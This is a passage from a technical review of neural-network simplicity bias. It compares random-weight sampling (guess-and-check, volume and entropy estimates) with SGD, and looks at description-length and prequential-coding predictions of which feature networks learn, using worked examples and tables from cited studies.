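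Gradient descent on the squared error gives different odds, even though it is an exact Bayesian sampler in this case. Mingard and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Matthews and colleagues that, in linear regression, gradient descent from Gaussian starting weights produces exact samples from the posterior. But the squared error requires outputs of exactly 1 and −1, which is stricter than requiring the right labels. Gradient descent chooses colour 66% of the time if the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1, but chooses shape only about once in 80,000 runs if the standard deviation is 0.1. The ratio of prior probabilities is 3.9 in both cases, because changing the size of all the weights doesn't change the labels. So the equation holds even for an exact sampler only if training conditions on the labels alone.

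Mingard and colleagues' experiments don't test the equation for competing features, because their test images came from the same source as the training images and so included no constructed conflict inputs. The earlier experiments with Adam and Muon are more direct evidence, and they contradict the prediction that the optimiser has no effect, at least for features of similar difficulty.

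## Testing the sampling account by drawing weights at random

Mingard and colleagues had to approximate the Bayesian sampler because almost no random network fits 10,000 images. With a tiny training set, researchers can run the sampler directly. *Guess-and-check* draws all the weights at random and repeats until the network classifies every training example correctly. Each network it finds is an exact draw from the posterior over functions, and the method works for networks of any width. If these networks are as accurate on test data as trained ones, SGD adds little to the generalization that the architecture already provides.

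The method quickly becomes too slow as the training set grows. A network that labelled images by coin flips would fit 16 images once in 65,536 tries on average, and 32 images once in 4.3 billion. With ten classes, 30 images would take about $10^{30}$ tries.

### A dispute over 16 images

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2022) proposed the volume hypothesis after running guess-and-check on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used 2 to 32 training images and LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights. A network of this size can fit the training images and still misclassify 10,000 test images. But the random networks that fitted the training images were about as accurate on test images as networks trained with SGD.

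Chiang and colleagues compared accuracy only among networks with similar losses. Multiplying a ReLU network's weights by a large number can lower its loss without changing any of its answers, so they first rescaled each layer to a standard size and then grouped the networks by their rescaled loss. In slides for a talk called *Loss landscape is all you need*, they acknowledge that SGD would have done much better without this grouping, because most random networks have higher losses. Their result therefore supports only the claim that SGD is no more accurate than random sampling *at the same loss*.

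In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), Peleg and Hein challenged even this claim. They collected 2,000 networks with SGD and 2,000 with guess-and-check, all fitting the same 16 images of zeros and sevens. When they drew the weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess-and-check. When they used a standard initialisation, which scales the starting weights to the size of each layer, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%.

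Weights between −1 and 1 are large for this network, so its scores are also large. Once every image is on the correct side of the boundary, the loss is close to zero and SGD almost stops, even if the boundary is close to some of the images. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess-and-check, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number doesn't change which class has the higher score.

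Peleg and Hein also objected to how Chiang and colleagues rescaled the loss. Dividing by the size of the weights only roughly approximates dividing by the network's steepest slope, and the approximation gets worse as networks get wider. Wider random networks looked more accurate at a given loss under the original rescaling, but less accurate when Peleg and Hein divided by the steepest slope they found on the training and test images. They therefore based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which doesn't depend on rescaling.

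By that measure, widening the network improved SGD but barely changed guess-and-check. Adding layers made guess-and-check worse, and made SGD either worse or no better. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, at least for training sets this small.

Another of their experiments tests the sampling account more directly. They started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found, which already fitted all 16 images. Further training improved test accuracy in almost every case. If SGD were just another way of sampling from the weights that fit the images, average accuracy would have stayed the same.

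### Measuring volume without guessing

Physicists have methods for estimating how many states of a system have a given energy, even when that number varies by many orders of magnitude from one energy to another. The same methods can estimate how much of the weight space has a given combination of training and test accuracy. The logarithm of that volume is called the *entropy*.

In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Zhang (2022) applied one of these methods to a small network trained to separate points arranged in a spiral. Among the networks that fitted the training data, those in the largest volume of weight space had very high test accuracy. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to four tasks. The most common kind of network that fitted the training data generally did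 better than networks trained with SGD. This advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one task it had faded by the time the width reached 1,000 units.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko suggest that the amount of training data explains the conflict between these results and those of Peleg and Hein. To test this, they used networks whose weights are all either +1 or −1, with training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes. The base network has 75,958 weights, a deeper one has 76,282 and a wider one has 151,862.

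They estimated the volumes with the Wang-Landau algorithm, which takes a random walk through the possible networks:

1. Start with the same estimated volume for every combination of training and test accuracy.
2. Propose a new network by flipping the signs of a few weights, usually between three and nine.
3. Move to the new network if its combination has a lower estimated volume than the current one. If the new estimate is higher, move with a probability equal to the old estimate divided by the new one.
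4. Multiply the estimate for the combination the walk is now at by a factor $f$, which makes later visits less likely.
5. Once the walk has visited all the combinations about equally often, replace $f$ by its square root and continue. Stop when $f$ is very close to 1.

Without step 3, the walk would visit one combination 1,000 times as often as another if its volume were 1,000 times as large. With step 3, the visits even out only when the estimate for the larger combination is also 1,000 times as high, so the final estimates are proportional to the true volumes. To save time, Pakman and colleagues ran several walks at once over overlapping ranges of accuracy, and covered only the range around the largest volume. The longest run still took 645 hours.

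The table shows the base network's test accuracy on MNIST. The second column gives the test accuracy that occupies the most volume in weight space, counting only networks that fit every training image. A network drawn at random from that set would almost always have an accuracy close to this value. Full-batch gradient descent uses all the training images at every step, and both training methods use the Adam optimiser.

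| Training images | Random sampling | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD with small batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

The gap between random sampling and full-batch gradient descent shrank from 30.2 points to 13.5. For all three networks on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the gap was smaller with 600 images than with 30, but it was still between 5.4 and 13.5 points with 600. The gap didn't always shrink with more images. For the deeper network on MNIST, it grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images, though accuracy varied by several points between training runs.

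A gap in percentage points tends to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy, so comparing their errors is also useful. On MNIST, the random base network makes 1.7 times as many errors as the one trained by full-batch gradient descent with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. The ratio also rises for the other two networks on MNIST, but it falls for all three on Fashion-MNIST. It also falls for the base network on MNIST if the comparison is with SGD instead of full-batch gradient descent. The shrinking gap is therefore weaker evidence that random sampling catches up than it appears.

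The amount of data can't fully explain the earlier disagreement either. Pakman and colleagues describe Yang and colleagues' experiments as using large samples, but the MNIST experiment used 250 training images, which is within the range where Pakman and colleagues found a clear advantage for gradient descent. Network size may matter as much as the amount of data, since the MNIST experiment used a network with only 362 weights, and Yang and colleagues found a smaller advantage for random sampling in wider networks.

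For much larger training sets, the best evidence is still Mingard and colleagues' Gaussian-process estimate. With 10,000 training images, it slightly outperformed SGD, but it assumes infinitely wide networks.

### When random networks should generalise

Buzaglo and colleagues proved in 2024 that guess-and-check generalises well if a much smaller network could have produced the labels. They counted the settings of the large network's weights that reproduce the small one. Suppose each layer of the large network has 1,000 units and the small network needs only 10 of them. Each of those 10 units has 1,000 incoming weights, of which 10 must match the small network and 990 must be zero. That fixes 10,000 of the layer's million weights. The rest can take any values, because the other 990 units have no effect on the output.

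Let $p$ be the probability that a random draw computes the small network's function. A function with an error rate above $\epsilon$ fits $n$ random training examples with a probability below $(1-\epsilon)^n$. Averaged over training sets, the share of fitting draws with an error rate above $\epsilon$ is therefore at most

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)^n}{p}.$$

If $p$ is $2^{-100}$, 1,500 examples are enough to ensure that fewer than one in a thousand of the networks that fit them have an error rate above 5%. The number of examples needed grows with $\log(1/p)$, which depends on how many weights the small network fixes rather than on how many the large network has.

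The original proof requires weights that take only certain separate values. With continuous weights, the probability of hitting the required values exactly is zero. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, solve this problem by showing how far each weight can move before the output changes too much. If the small network has width $w$ and depth $d$, and the large one has width $W$ and depth $D$, their bound on the error is roughly

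$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n},$$

apart from constants and logarithms. They also cover training sets in which some labels are wrong, even though the random network has to fit those labels too. If a share $\epsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the bound is at least of order $W\epsilon$, so with a width of 100 and 1% wrong labels it guarantees nothing.

These bounds weaken as the large network gets wider. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that guess-and-check itself fails in one setting. The task is to recover a table of numbers from a few weighted sums of its entries. In the paper's experiments, the table is 5 by 5, each row and each column has its own number, and each entry is its row's number times its column's number. Such a table has only nine free numbers, so the 15 sums provided can be enough to identify it. The network represents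 the table as a product of weight matrices.

With two matrices, each entry of the table is a sum of products, one per hidden unit. As the network gets wider, the entries of a random table behave increasingly like independent draws from a bell curve. Fitting the 15 sums then gives no information about the remaining ten directions in which the table can vary, and guess-and-check does no better on them than weights drawn without using the data. Gradient descent from small starting weights still recovers the table, so the optimiser is essential here.

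Depth has the opposite effect. A single direction dominates the product of many random matrices, so each entry in the resulting table is close to a number for its row times a number for its column. Alexander and colleagues prove that if the true table has this form, guess-and-check almost always finds it when the network has enough layers. It succeeds because the prior of random deep networks is concentrated near tables of this form.

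The failure in wide networks also depends on the inputs. Each column of the table is the network's output on an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and no two of these inputs share a nonzero entry. Photographs overlap in many pixels, so a wide random network's outputs on them are correlated, and fitting the training images affects its outputs on test images.

Differences like these may explain why researchers disagree about how size affects random networks that fit the data:

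| Work | Effect of more width | Effect of more depth |
|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | better, at equal rescaled loss | – |
| Peleg and Hein | little change | worse |
| Zhang | – | better |
| Pakman and colleagues | usually better | mixed |
| Alexander and colleagues | worse | better |

### Equal accuracy with opposite answers

The image experiments all measure accuracy on ordinary test images, so they can't show which feature a network uses when two features each predict the label perfectly. The random networks could all use shape and the trained ones colour without any difference in accuracy. Conversely, networks trained with SGD could be more accurate than random ones because they use the same feature with fewer mistakes.

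The theorem about small networks has the same limitation. If one small network computes the colour rule and another computes the shape rule, the theorem applies to both. It guarantees that a randomly drawn network that fits the training data will usually agree with both small networks on ordinary test images, where the two rules give the same answer. Pakman and colleagues make a related criticism of the volume hypothesis, arguing that whether a network generalises well depends on the test data as well as the training set.

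*The Grokked Illusion* (2026) describes a difference between sampled and trained networks that their good test accuracy didn't reveal. Both had learned modular arithmetic and then memorised new data with noisy labels. Accuracy on the original task stayed at about 95% for networks sampled from the high-entropy region, but fell to about 75% for those trained with the optimiser AdamW. This experiment measures how well the networks retain the original task during further training, so it doesn't show which features they use.

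A result about Bayesian networks is closer to the problem of conflict inputs. In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues found that these networks can do worse than ordinary trained ones when the test images differ from the training images. For example, the corner pixels of MNIST digits are black in every training image. The weights attached to those pixels don't affect the training loss, so in a posterior sample they are still random draws from the prior. If noise in a test image brightens the corners, these random weights change the network's output. Ordinary training with weight decay shrinks the same weights to zero, so the noise has little effect.

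The same thing happens in any direction that the training data leave undetermined. For models that are linear in their weights, *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (Boopathy, Yue and colleagues, 2024) writes the weights of a random fitting model as the sum of the smallest weight vector that fits the data and a random vector that has no effect on any training output.

In the linear model with a colour input of scale 3 and a shape input of scale 1, the smallest fitting weights are 0.3 and 0.1. The random part can raise the colour weight by any amount if it lowers the shape weight by three times as much, because the two changes cancel on red circles and blue squares. On a blue circle they add up. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1, the output is

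$$f(\text{blue circle}) = -0.8 - 1.9\,z,$$

where $z$ is a random number from the standard normal distribution. The model follows colour when the output is negative, which gives the 66% found earlier for gradient descent from starting weights of this size. Adding a little weight decay removes the random part, so the model then follows colour every time.

One could test the sampling account's predictions about feature choice in real networks by running guess-and-check on a handful of red circles and blue squares. This would mean drawing random weights until many networks fit the data, then counting how many classify a blue circle by its colour, and comparing the result with networks trained by SGD from many random starts. With larger training sets, random weights would almost never fit the data, so one would have to estimate the volume of weights that use each feature.

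## Predicting the chosen feature from volume and description length

In 2021, Scimeca and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the weight space belongs to each feature when each of several features alone predicts every label. This was the most direct early test of the volume account on such features. They also estimated each feature's complexity to see whether networks choose the simplest. Marty and colleagues later used a related idea to make numerical predictions, by counting the bits needed to describe a rule.

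### Four features that predict the same label

The images came from DSprites, a collection of white figures on a black background that vary in shape, size, orientation and position. Scimeca and colleagues added colour, which gave nearly three million images. They then built training sets with three classes, where colour, shape, size or orientation alone was enough to identify the class and position varied at random.

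The researchers trained a fully connected network, a 20-layer residual network (ResNet20) and a vision transformer, each from ten random starts. They tested the networks on images with every combination of features. When they counted colour as the right answer, all three types scored nearly 100%. The fully connected network and the transformer scored 33.3% on each of the other features, which is what a network that uses only colour must score with three classes. ResNet20 also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers stopped tying colour to the label, networks relied mainly on scale.

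The results were less clear on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, where ethnicity, gender and age each identified which of two classes an image belonged to. Networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no single feature accounted for their answers. Scimeca and colleagues suggest that the networks were using an unlabelled property, but a combination of the labelled features could produce the same pattern. For example, a majority vote of ethnicity, gender and age classifies every training image correctly and agrees with each feature on six of the eight possible combinations, or 75%.

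In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 100 networks per dataset. All 100 relied most on colour in DSprites and on ethnicity in UTKFace. If the probability of choosing colour were below 97%, all 100 networks would choose it less than 5% of the time, so the odds for colour were probably at least 32 to 1. When the researchers trained the networks to disagree with one another on images with new combinations of features, at least 84% still relied most on colour.

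### Estimating the space around each solution

Scimeca and colleagues wanted to compare the weights of colour networks with those of shape or orientation networks, but training on the ambiguous images almost always produced colour networks. To get the other kinds, they trained on images with every combination of features, labelled by a single feature. They trained the colour networks the same way to keep the comparison fair. They then examined the weight space around the resulting ResNet20 networks in three ways.

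- They moved the weights in random directions and recorded how fast the loss on the ambiguous images rose. It rose fastest around orientation networks, while colour networks lay in wide, flat regions.
- They moved the weights a random distance, retrained the network for 50 passes, and checked which feature it then used. Colour networks returned to colour even from far away. The others gradually switched to colour as the distance grew. The distance at which a network switches is their measure of the size of its basin of attraction.
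- They joined pairs of networks by a curve of weights along which the training loss stayed near zero. Between a colour network and an orientation network, the weights gave the colour rule for most of the way.

To measure each feature's complexity, they looked for the smallest ResNet20 that could learn it with less than 1% error on the training images, and counted that network's weights. None of the networks they tried could learn orientation this well.

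| Feature | Order of preference | Order of basin size | Weights needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1 | 1,200 |
| Scale | 2 | 3 | 4,600 |
| Shape | 3 | 2 | 17,600 |
| Orientation | 4 | 4 | more than 273,000 |

The complexity order matches the order of preference exactly, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The basin order swaps scale and shape. Four of the 24 possible orders match the preferences at least that well, so the basin order's match is weak evidence.

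The swap is also a serious problem because volume in $n$ dimensions grows as the $n$-th power of the radius. In a network with 270,000 weights, a basin that is 1% wider in every direction has about $10^{1,167}$ times the volume. If the distances measured volume, shape would be overwhelmingly more common than scale, yet networks preferred scale.

The basin measurement also partly repeats the result it is meant to explain. A large enough random shift erases what the network had learned, so retraining it is much like training from a random start, which produces a network that relies on colour. The basin of every feature except colour must therefore have a limited size.

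Another weakness is that Scimeca and colleagues obtained their shape networks, a less preferred solution, by training on labelled conflict inputs, which the ambiguous data does not contain. These networks may sit in a different part of the weight space from most of the shape networks that fit the ambiguous data. The volume account depends on the total volume of all such networks, but the measurements describe only the surroundings of a few. Flatness is also a problematic measure because rescaling the layers of a ReLU network changes how steep the loss is around it without changing its outputs. On the faces, the loss was steepest around gender networks, even though networks preferred gender to age.

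Other accounts would also predict this order of preference. A network can compute scale, like colour, from a sum over pixels, so gradient descent probably learns these two features fastest, whether or not they also fill more of the weight space.

### Counting the rules that fit

With three colours and three shapes, there are nine combinations. Suppose the training data contain only red circles, blue squares and green triangles, each with its own class. Training then fixes the answers for three combinations and leaves six open. Each of these can receive any of three answers, so the number of rules that fit is

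$$3^6 = 729.$$

Of the 729 rules, one uses only colour and one uses only shape. In 64 of the 729, every conflict input gets the class that its colour or its shape indicates. The other 665 give at least one conflict input a class that neither feature indicates. With four features of three values each, as in DSprites, training fixes the class of 3 of the 81 combinations and leaves about $1.6\times10^{37}$ possible rules, four of which use a single feature.

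A random draw gives the colour rule nearly every time only if colour is more likely than all the other rules combined. Even if colour were 500 times as likely as each of the 727 rules other than pure colour and pure shape, those rules together would still be more likely than colour.

Suppose the shape rule is 10 bits more complex than the colour rule. Under the complexity bound, a rule with complexity $K$ has probability at most $2^{-aK+b}$. The 10-bit gap makes colour $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times as likely as shape only if the slope $a$ is 1 and both rules are as likely as the bound allows. If the slope is 0.2 instead, colour is 4 times as likely.

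Simple outputs often have probabilities far below the bound. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) gives examples from RNA, where some folded shapes are simple because they are symmetric, but random sequences rarely produce them. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) reports that simple but improbable outputs are very common in the systems it examines, and that outputs of equal complexity differ widely in probability.

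The missing bits can't be recovered from the weight counts in the table either. Colour and scale differ by 3,400 weights. Even at one bit per weight, a slope of 1 would give odds of about $10^{1,023}$ to 1. The experiments are consistent with those odds, but also with odds of 32 to 1. The counts predict which feature the network favours, but are almost no use for predicting how often it chooses that feature.

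### Which inputs to measure complexity on

The colour rule and the shape rule give identical answers on the training images, so they are equally complex there. Any difference in complexity must come from other inputs, and it depends on which ones are included.

One option is to include only the nine combinations of colour and shape. If we list them colour by colour, the colour rule produces 111222333 and the shape rule produces 123123123. If we list them shape by shape, the two strings swap. Neither rule is simpler, because exchanging colour and shape turns each rule into the other. Once a program can recognise colours and shapes, it can specify any of the 729 rules by listing six answers, which takes about 9.5 bits.

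The difference must therefore come mainly from extracting colour and shape from the pixels. Measuring this on every possible arrangement of pixels would hardly help, because nearly all such images are noise and contain no shape. Scimeca and colleagues reasonably used images of single objects with every combination of features, but the measured complexity then depends on images absent from the ambiguous training set.

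Probability is easier to define. It is how often a random network that fits the training data classifies a chosen set of conflict inputs by colour. The choice of inputs still matters. The test images used by Mingard and colleagues included no constructed conflict inputs, and on images like those the colour rule and the shape rule would count as the same function.

Scherlis and Belrose face the same choice when they measure local volume. Several pixels were never used in one set of digit images, so the weights attached to them could change by any amount without affecting any measured output. The linear model has the same problem, because changes to its colour and shape weights can cancel on red circles and blue squares. If outputs are measured only on those images, a colour network and a shape network belong to the same unbounded region, but adding a blue circle to the measurement separates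 them.

Local volume is also hard to measure precisely enough to predict which feature a network will choose. Scherlis and Belrose interpret its negative logarithm as a description length, since a larger region takes fewer bits to locate. They estimate this length at about 1.2 billion bits for the language model Pythia 31M. A gap of 10 bits between two features would be less than a hundred-millionth of that.

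Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, make the link between volume and description length exact by building a code in which a hypothesis costs

$$\log_2\frac{\text{total volume of the weight space}}{\text{volume of weights close to the hypothesis}}.$$

Under this code, a difference of 10 bits always means a 1,024-fold difference in volume. But like a complexity measure defined by the prior, the code can't explain why one hypothesis has more volume than another. "Close" here means making similar predictions on the data distribution, so colour and shape would share a codeword unless that distribution included inputs where the two conflict.

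Urdshals and colleagues prove that, with $n$ examples, the number of bits needed to describe a rule grows roughly as $\lambda\log_2 n$. The *learning coefficient* $\lambda$ measures how fast the volume of weights that fit well enough shrinks as a closer fit is required. If two rules differed by 1 in $\lambda$, their description lengths would differ by about 10 bits with 1,000 examples and 20 bits with a million. In language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, they found that models with a higher estimated $\lambda$ were usually less compressible, but they did not test whether $\lambda$ predicts which feature a network chooses.

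### Predicting when a network switches features

Marty and colleagues use a *two-part code*, which first describes a rule and then describes the labels with the rule's help. Let $L$ be the number of bits needed to state the rule, and let $\ell$ be the average number of bits per label needed to correct its predictions. For $N$ training examples, the total is

$$L + N\ell.$$

The network should use whichever rule has the lower total, so it should switch from colour to digit shape at

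$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{digit}} - L_{\text{colour}}}{\ell_{\text{colour}} - \ell_{\text{digit}}}.$$

For example, suppose the digit rule is always right and takes 811 bits more to state than the colour rule.

| Colour matches the label | Correction cost per label | Predicted switch to the digit |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of the time | 0.811 bits | 1,000 examples |
| 90% | 0.469 bits | about 1,700 examples |
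| 99% | 0.081 bits | about 10,000 examples |
| 100% | 0 | never |

To estimate $L$, Marty and colleagues use *prequential coding*. A hypothetical sender has a set of images and their labels, while a receiver has only the images. Both have the same untrained network and training procedure.

1. The sender transmits a first block of labels, using the untrained network's predictions. A label to which the network gives probability $q$ costs $\log_2(1/q)$ bits.
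2. Both train the network on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses the trained network's predictions to encode the next block, and they repeat the process.

By the end, the receiver can reproduce the trained network although the sender has never transmitted a weight. Marty and colleagues take the cost of the network to be the extra bits spent before its predictions reached their final quality:

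$$L \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{p_i(y_i\mid x_i)} - \log_2\frac{1}{p_N(y_i\mid x_i)}\right],$$

where $p_i$ is the network available when the sender encodes label $i$, and $p_N$ is the final one. Suppose the first 100 labels cost 1 bit each, the next 100 cost 0.5 bits, and all later ones cost 0.1 bits. Then $L$ is 90 + 40 = 130 bits. A rule is simple on this measure if the network needs few examples to learn it.

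The images were handwritten digits, and the task was to tell whether a digit was 5 or more. In one group of images, digits below 5 were green and the rest were red, and in the other group the colours were reversed. Some experiments added a watermark, a random pattern in the last column of pixels that revealed the group. A network could combine colour and watermark to find the label, but only by memorising which patterns belonged to which group.

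The first experiment had no watermark, and 75% of the images came from the same group. Colour therefore matched the label 75% of the time, while the digit always matched it. Networks relied on colour when the training set was small and on the digit when it was large.

In the second experiment the groups were equal in size, so colour alone was useless. Each group had 50 patterns. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels before colouring the images, so only colour and watermark together could predict every label. The network's reliance on the shape of the digit peaked at intermediate training set sizes, then fell as more data led the network to use the watermark instead.

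To find the observed switching point, Marty and colleagues shuffled each feature in the test images and looked for the training-set size at which shuffling the second feature began to hurt performance more than shuffling the first. They varied the reliability of the features and the number of watermark patterns. Across these settings, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. They also report that the predicted values were close to the observed ones, which a high correlation alone does not guarantee. The main discrepancy was that networks shifted gradually from one feature to the other, while the theory predicts an abrupt switch.

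This is an impressive result for a theory with no constants fitted to the switching points, but it comes from one small fully connected network, because the method requires training a new network for every point on every learning curve. The researchers also chose which features to compare, and the theory can't predict reliance on a feature they left out.

### Two label-perfect features

When two features predict every label correctly, neither needs any bits to correct errors, so the network should learn the one with the shorter description at every dataset size. Such a pair has no switching point and so can't have contributed to the correlation of 0.976.

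If description length decides which rule the network learns, a rule that is shorter by one bit should win as reliably as one that is shorter by 10,000 bits. Under the volume account, a gap of one bit in volume gives odds of 2 to 1, so different random starts should often give different winners. The experiments with colour can't separate the two predictions because colour was so much easier than the other features, but experiments with features of nearly equal difficulty could.

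In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) had already used prequential code lengths to predict feature choice. In their experiments, a target feature always matched the label, while a second feature failed to match it in a share of examples that the researchers varied from zero to 50%. At zero, both features matched the label perfectly. The researchers first gave a small recurrent network lists of ten numbers. The second feature was whether the list contained the number 2, and its code length was about 400 bits. The code lengths of the target features varied much more.

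| Target feature | Bits used to send 200,000 labels |
|---|---|
| The list contains a 1 | 290 |
| The list begins with a repeated number | 176,000 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 242,000 |
| The first number equals the last | 398,000 |

When the target was the presence of a 1, the network used it correctly once 0.1% of the examples contradicted the second feature. The network failed when the target was whether the first and last numbers were equal, even when a large share of the examples contradicted the second feature.

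Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned five language models to recognise grammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of features. They recorded the smallest share of contradicting examples at which each model learned to use the target almost perfectly. The easier the target was to extract relative to the second feature, as measured by code length, the smaller this share tended to be, with rank correlations from −0.50 for GPT-2 to −0.82 for BERT. When the target was the easier feature to extract, the models did not appear to depend on the other one even if no training example contradicted it. This supports the description-length prediction for label-perfect features, although Lovering and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that the difference in code length causes the choice. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applies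 the same measure to models trained by reinforcement learning.

### Whether the prediction is independent

Marty and colleagues measure a feature's description length by training the same kind of network after shuffling all the other features in the data. Both this method and the weight counts of Scimeca and colleagues give predictions that could turn out to be false, because neither uses the behaviour of the network trained on both features.

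But the measured code length already reflects much of what a theory of simplicity bias should explain. A feature may take few examples to learn because it varies slowly, because its kernel eigenvalue is large, or because a large share of possible weight settings implement its rule. Any of these would shorten its code, so accurate predictions from code lengths aren't evidence for one explanation over the others. Hermann and Lampinen come closer to an independent measure by decoding features from an untrained network, although they still have to train the decoder.

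Code length can also be far from the length of the shortest program. "The first number equals the last" takes a few words to state, yet sending its labels took 398,000 bits, almost twice the 200,000 bits needed to send the yes/no labels directly. The networks trained on the early blocks had overfitted, so they predicted later labels confidently and wrongly. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that a prequential code length depends on the learning algorithm and includes no separate penalty for the model's complexity.

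*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) calls the step from this total to the model's own description length useful but not rigorous. With random labels, for example, the loss on new data never falls, so the model's estimated description length is small, no matter how much a network would have to store to memorise the labels.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, justify the step more rigorously. They subtract the final network's loss on the training labels and prove that, under certain conditions, the remainder is on average at least as large as the description length of the trained weights. The training algorithm determines the code for the weights. Weights get a short codeword if the algorithm would often produce them from the same inputs, given the various labels those inputs could have had.

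The theorem can't rank two features that both predict the labels perfectly. If the inputs fully determine the labels, there is only one possible set of labels, and training with a fixed random seed can produce only one set of weights. This code needs zero bits to describe those weights, whichever feature they use. In experiments with 540 image classifiers, Yang and colleagues found that their measure had correlations of about 0.92 with the gap between training and test performance, which again concerns ordinary accuracy.

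Unlike the prior over functions, a code length can change with the optimiser, and this could be an advantage for predicting feature choice. In the experiment with digits and a bright pixel, networks trained with SGD favoured a different feature from those trained with Muon. Measuring the code length of each feature alone under both optimisers would show whether the feature with the shorter code changes too.

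## Boolean rules, where the accounts can be compared exactly

Nobody can calculate how often random weights make a network sort photographs by colour. For a rule with a few yes/no inputs one can, and one can also work out what gradient descent learns from the same data. Code each input and each label as +1 or −1. Every function of such inputs is a sum of products of inputs, each product with its own coefficient. The majority vote of three inputs, for example, is

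$$\tfrac12(x_1+x_2+x_3-x_1x_2x_3).$$

The *degree* of a product is the number of inputs in it, and is analogous to frequency for continuous inputs. The degree of a function is the highest degree among its products, so the majority vote has degree 3.

### The smallest case

Suppose there are two variables, $x_1=+1$ in every training example, and the label equals $x_2$. The rules $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ both predict every training label, but they disagree on the two inputs where $x_1=-1$. Each of these conflict inputs can have either label, so four functions fit the training data.

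| Rule | Answer at (−1, +1) | Answer at (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ | +1 | −1 |
| $x_1x_2$ | −1 | +1 |
| First mixed rule: −1 only at (+1, −1) | +1 | +1 |
| Second mixed rule: +1 only at (+1, +1) | −1 | −1 |

A perceptron with a bias term outputs the sign of $b+w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Here $b$, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are independent draws from the same normal distribution centred on zero.

1. The perceptron fits the data if $w_2>|b+w_1|$. The sum $b+w_1$ is $\sqrt2$ times as spread out as $w_2$, so this happens with probability $\arctan(1/\sqrt2)/\pi\approx0.196$.

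2. There are 16 functions of two inputs, and the perceptron can compute all of them except $x_1x_2$ and its opposite. Six of the remaining 14 depend on at most one input. The other eight give one of the four input patterns a different answer from the rest. Swapping the three weights or changing their signs turns any function into any other in its group, so each of the six has the same probability $p$ and each of the eight has the same probability $q$. Hence $6p+8q=1$.

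3. The fitting functions that the perceptron can compute are $x_2$, from the first group, and the two mixed rules, from the second. Hence $p+2q\approx0.196$. Solving the two equations gives $p\approx0.108$ and $q\approx0.044$.

4. Dividing by 0.196 gives $x_2$ a probability of about 0.55 and each mixed rule about 0.22. The probability of $x_1x_2$ is zero.

Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero weights, always learns $x_2$. The labels average zero, so $b$ and $w_1$ stay at zero while $w_2$ grows to 1.

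The same rule is therefore the most likely under both sampling and gradient descent, but its probability differs. If 100 trained perceptrons all used $x_2$, the sampling account would have correctly predicted the most common rule but wrongly predicted that 45 of the runs would use a different one.

### Changing the weights, the scale or the competitor

*Large initial weights.* Gradient descent from random weights brings $b+w_1$ to zero but leaves $b-w_1$ at its starting value. The output on a conflict input is $x_2+(b-w_1)$, so the perceptron uses $x_2$ only if $|b-w_1|<1$. This happens in 52% of runs if the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1, in 98% if it is 0.3, and practically always if it is 0.1. The sampler's figure is 55% for all three standard deviations.

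*Rescaled inputs.* Multiplying $x_2$ by a constant changes neither its degree nor what gradient descent learns from zero weights, although it changes the speed of learning. It does change the odds for the sampler:

| Scale of $x_2$ | Sampler chooses $x_2$ | Sampler chooses each mixed rule | Gradient descent from zero chooses $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 46% | 100% |
| 1 | 55% | 22% | 100% |
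| 3 | 85% | 8% | 100% |
| 10 | 96% | 2% | 100% |

When $x_2$ is small, the perceptron can fit the data only if $b$ and $w_1$ nearly cancel at $x_1=+1$. They then add together at $x_1=-1$ and usually outweigh the $x_2$ term. At a scale of 0.1, the two methods no longer agree even on which rule is favoured.

*Ties in degree.* Suppose instead that $x_1$ and $x_2$ both equal the label in every training example. By the same counting, the sampler chooses each of them 36% of the time and each of two mixed rules 14% of the time. Gradient descent from zero learns $(x_1+x_2)/2$, which is zero on both inputs where $x_1$ and $x_2$ disagree. From small random weights, it learns whichever variable starts with the larger weight, so it learns each one half the time and never learns a mixed rule.

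### Wide networks

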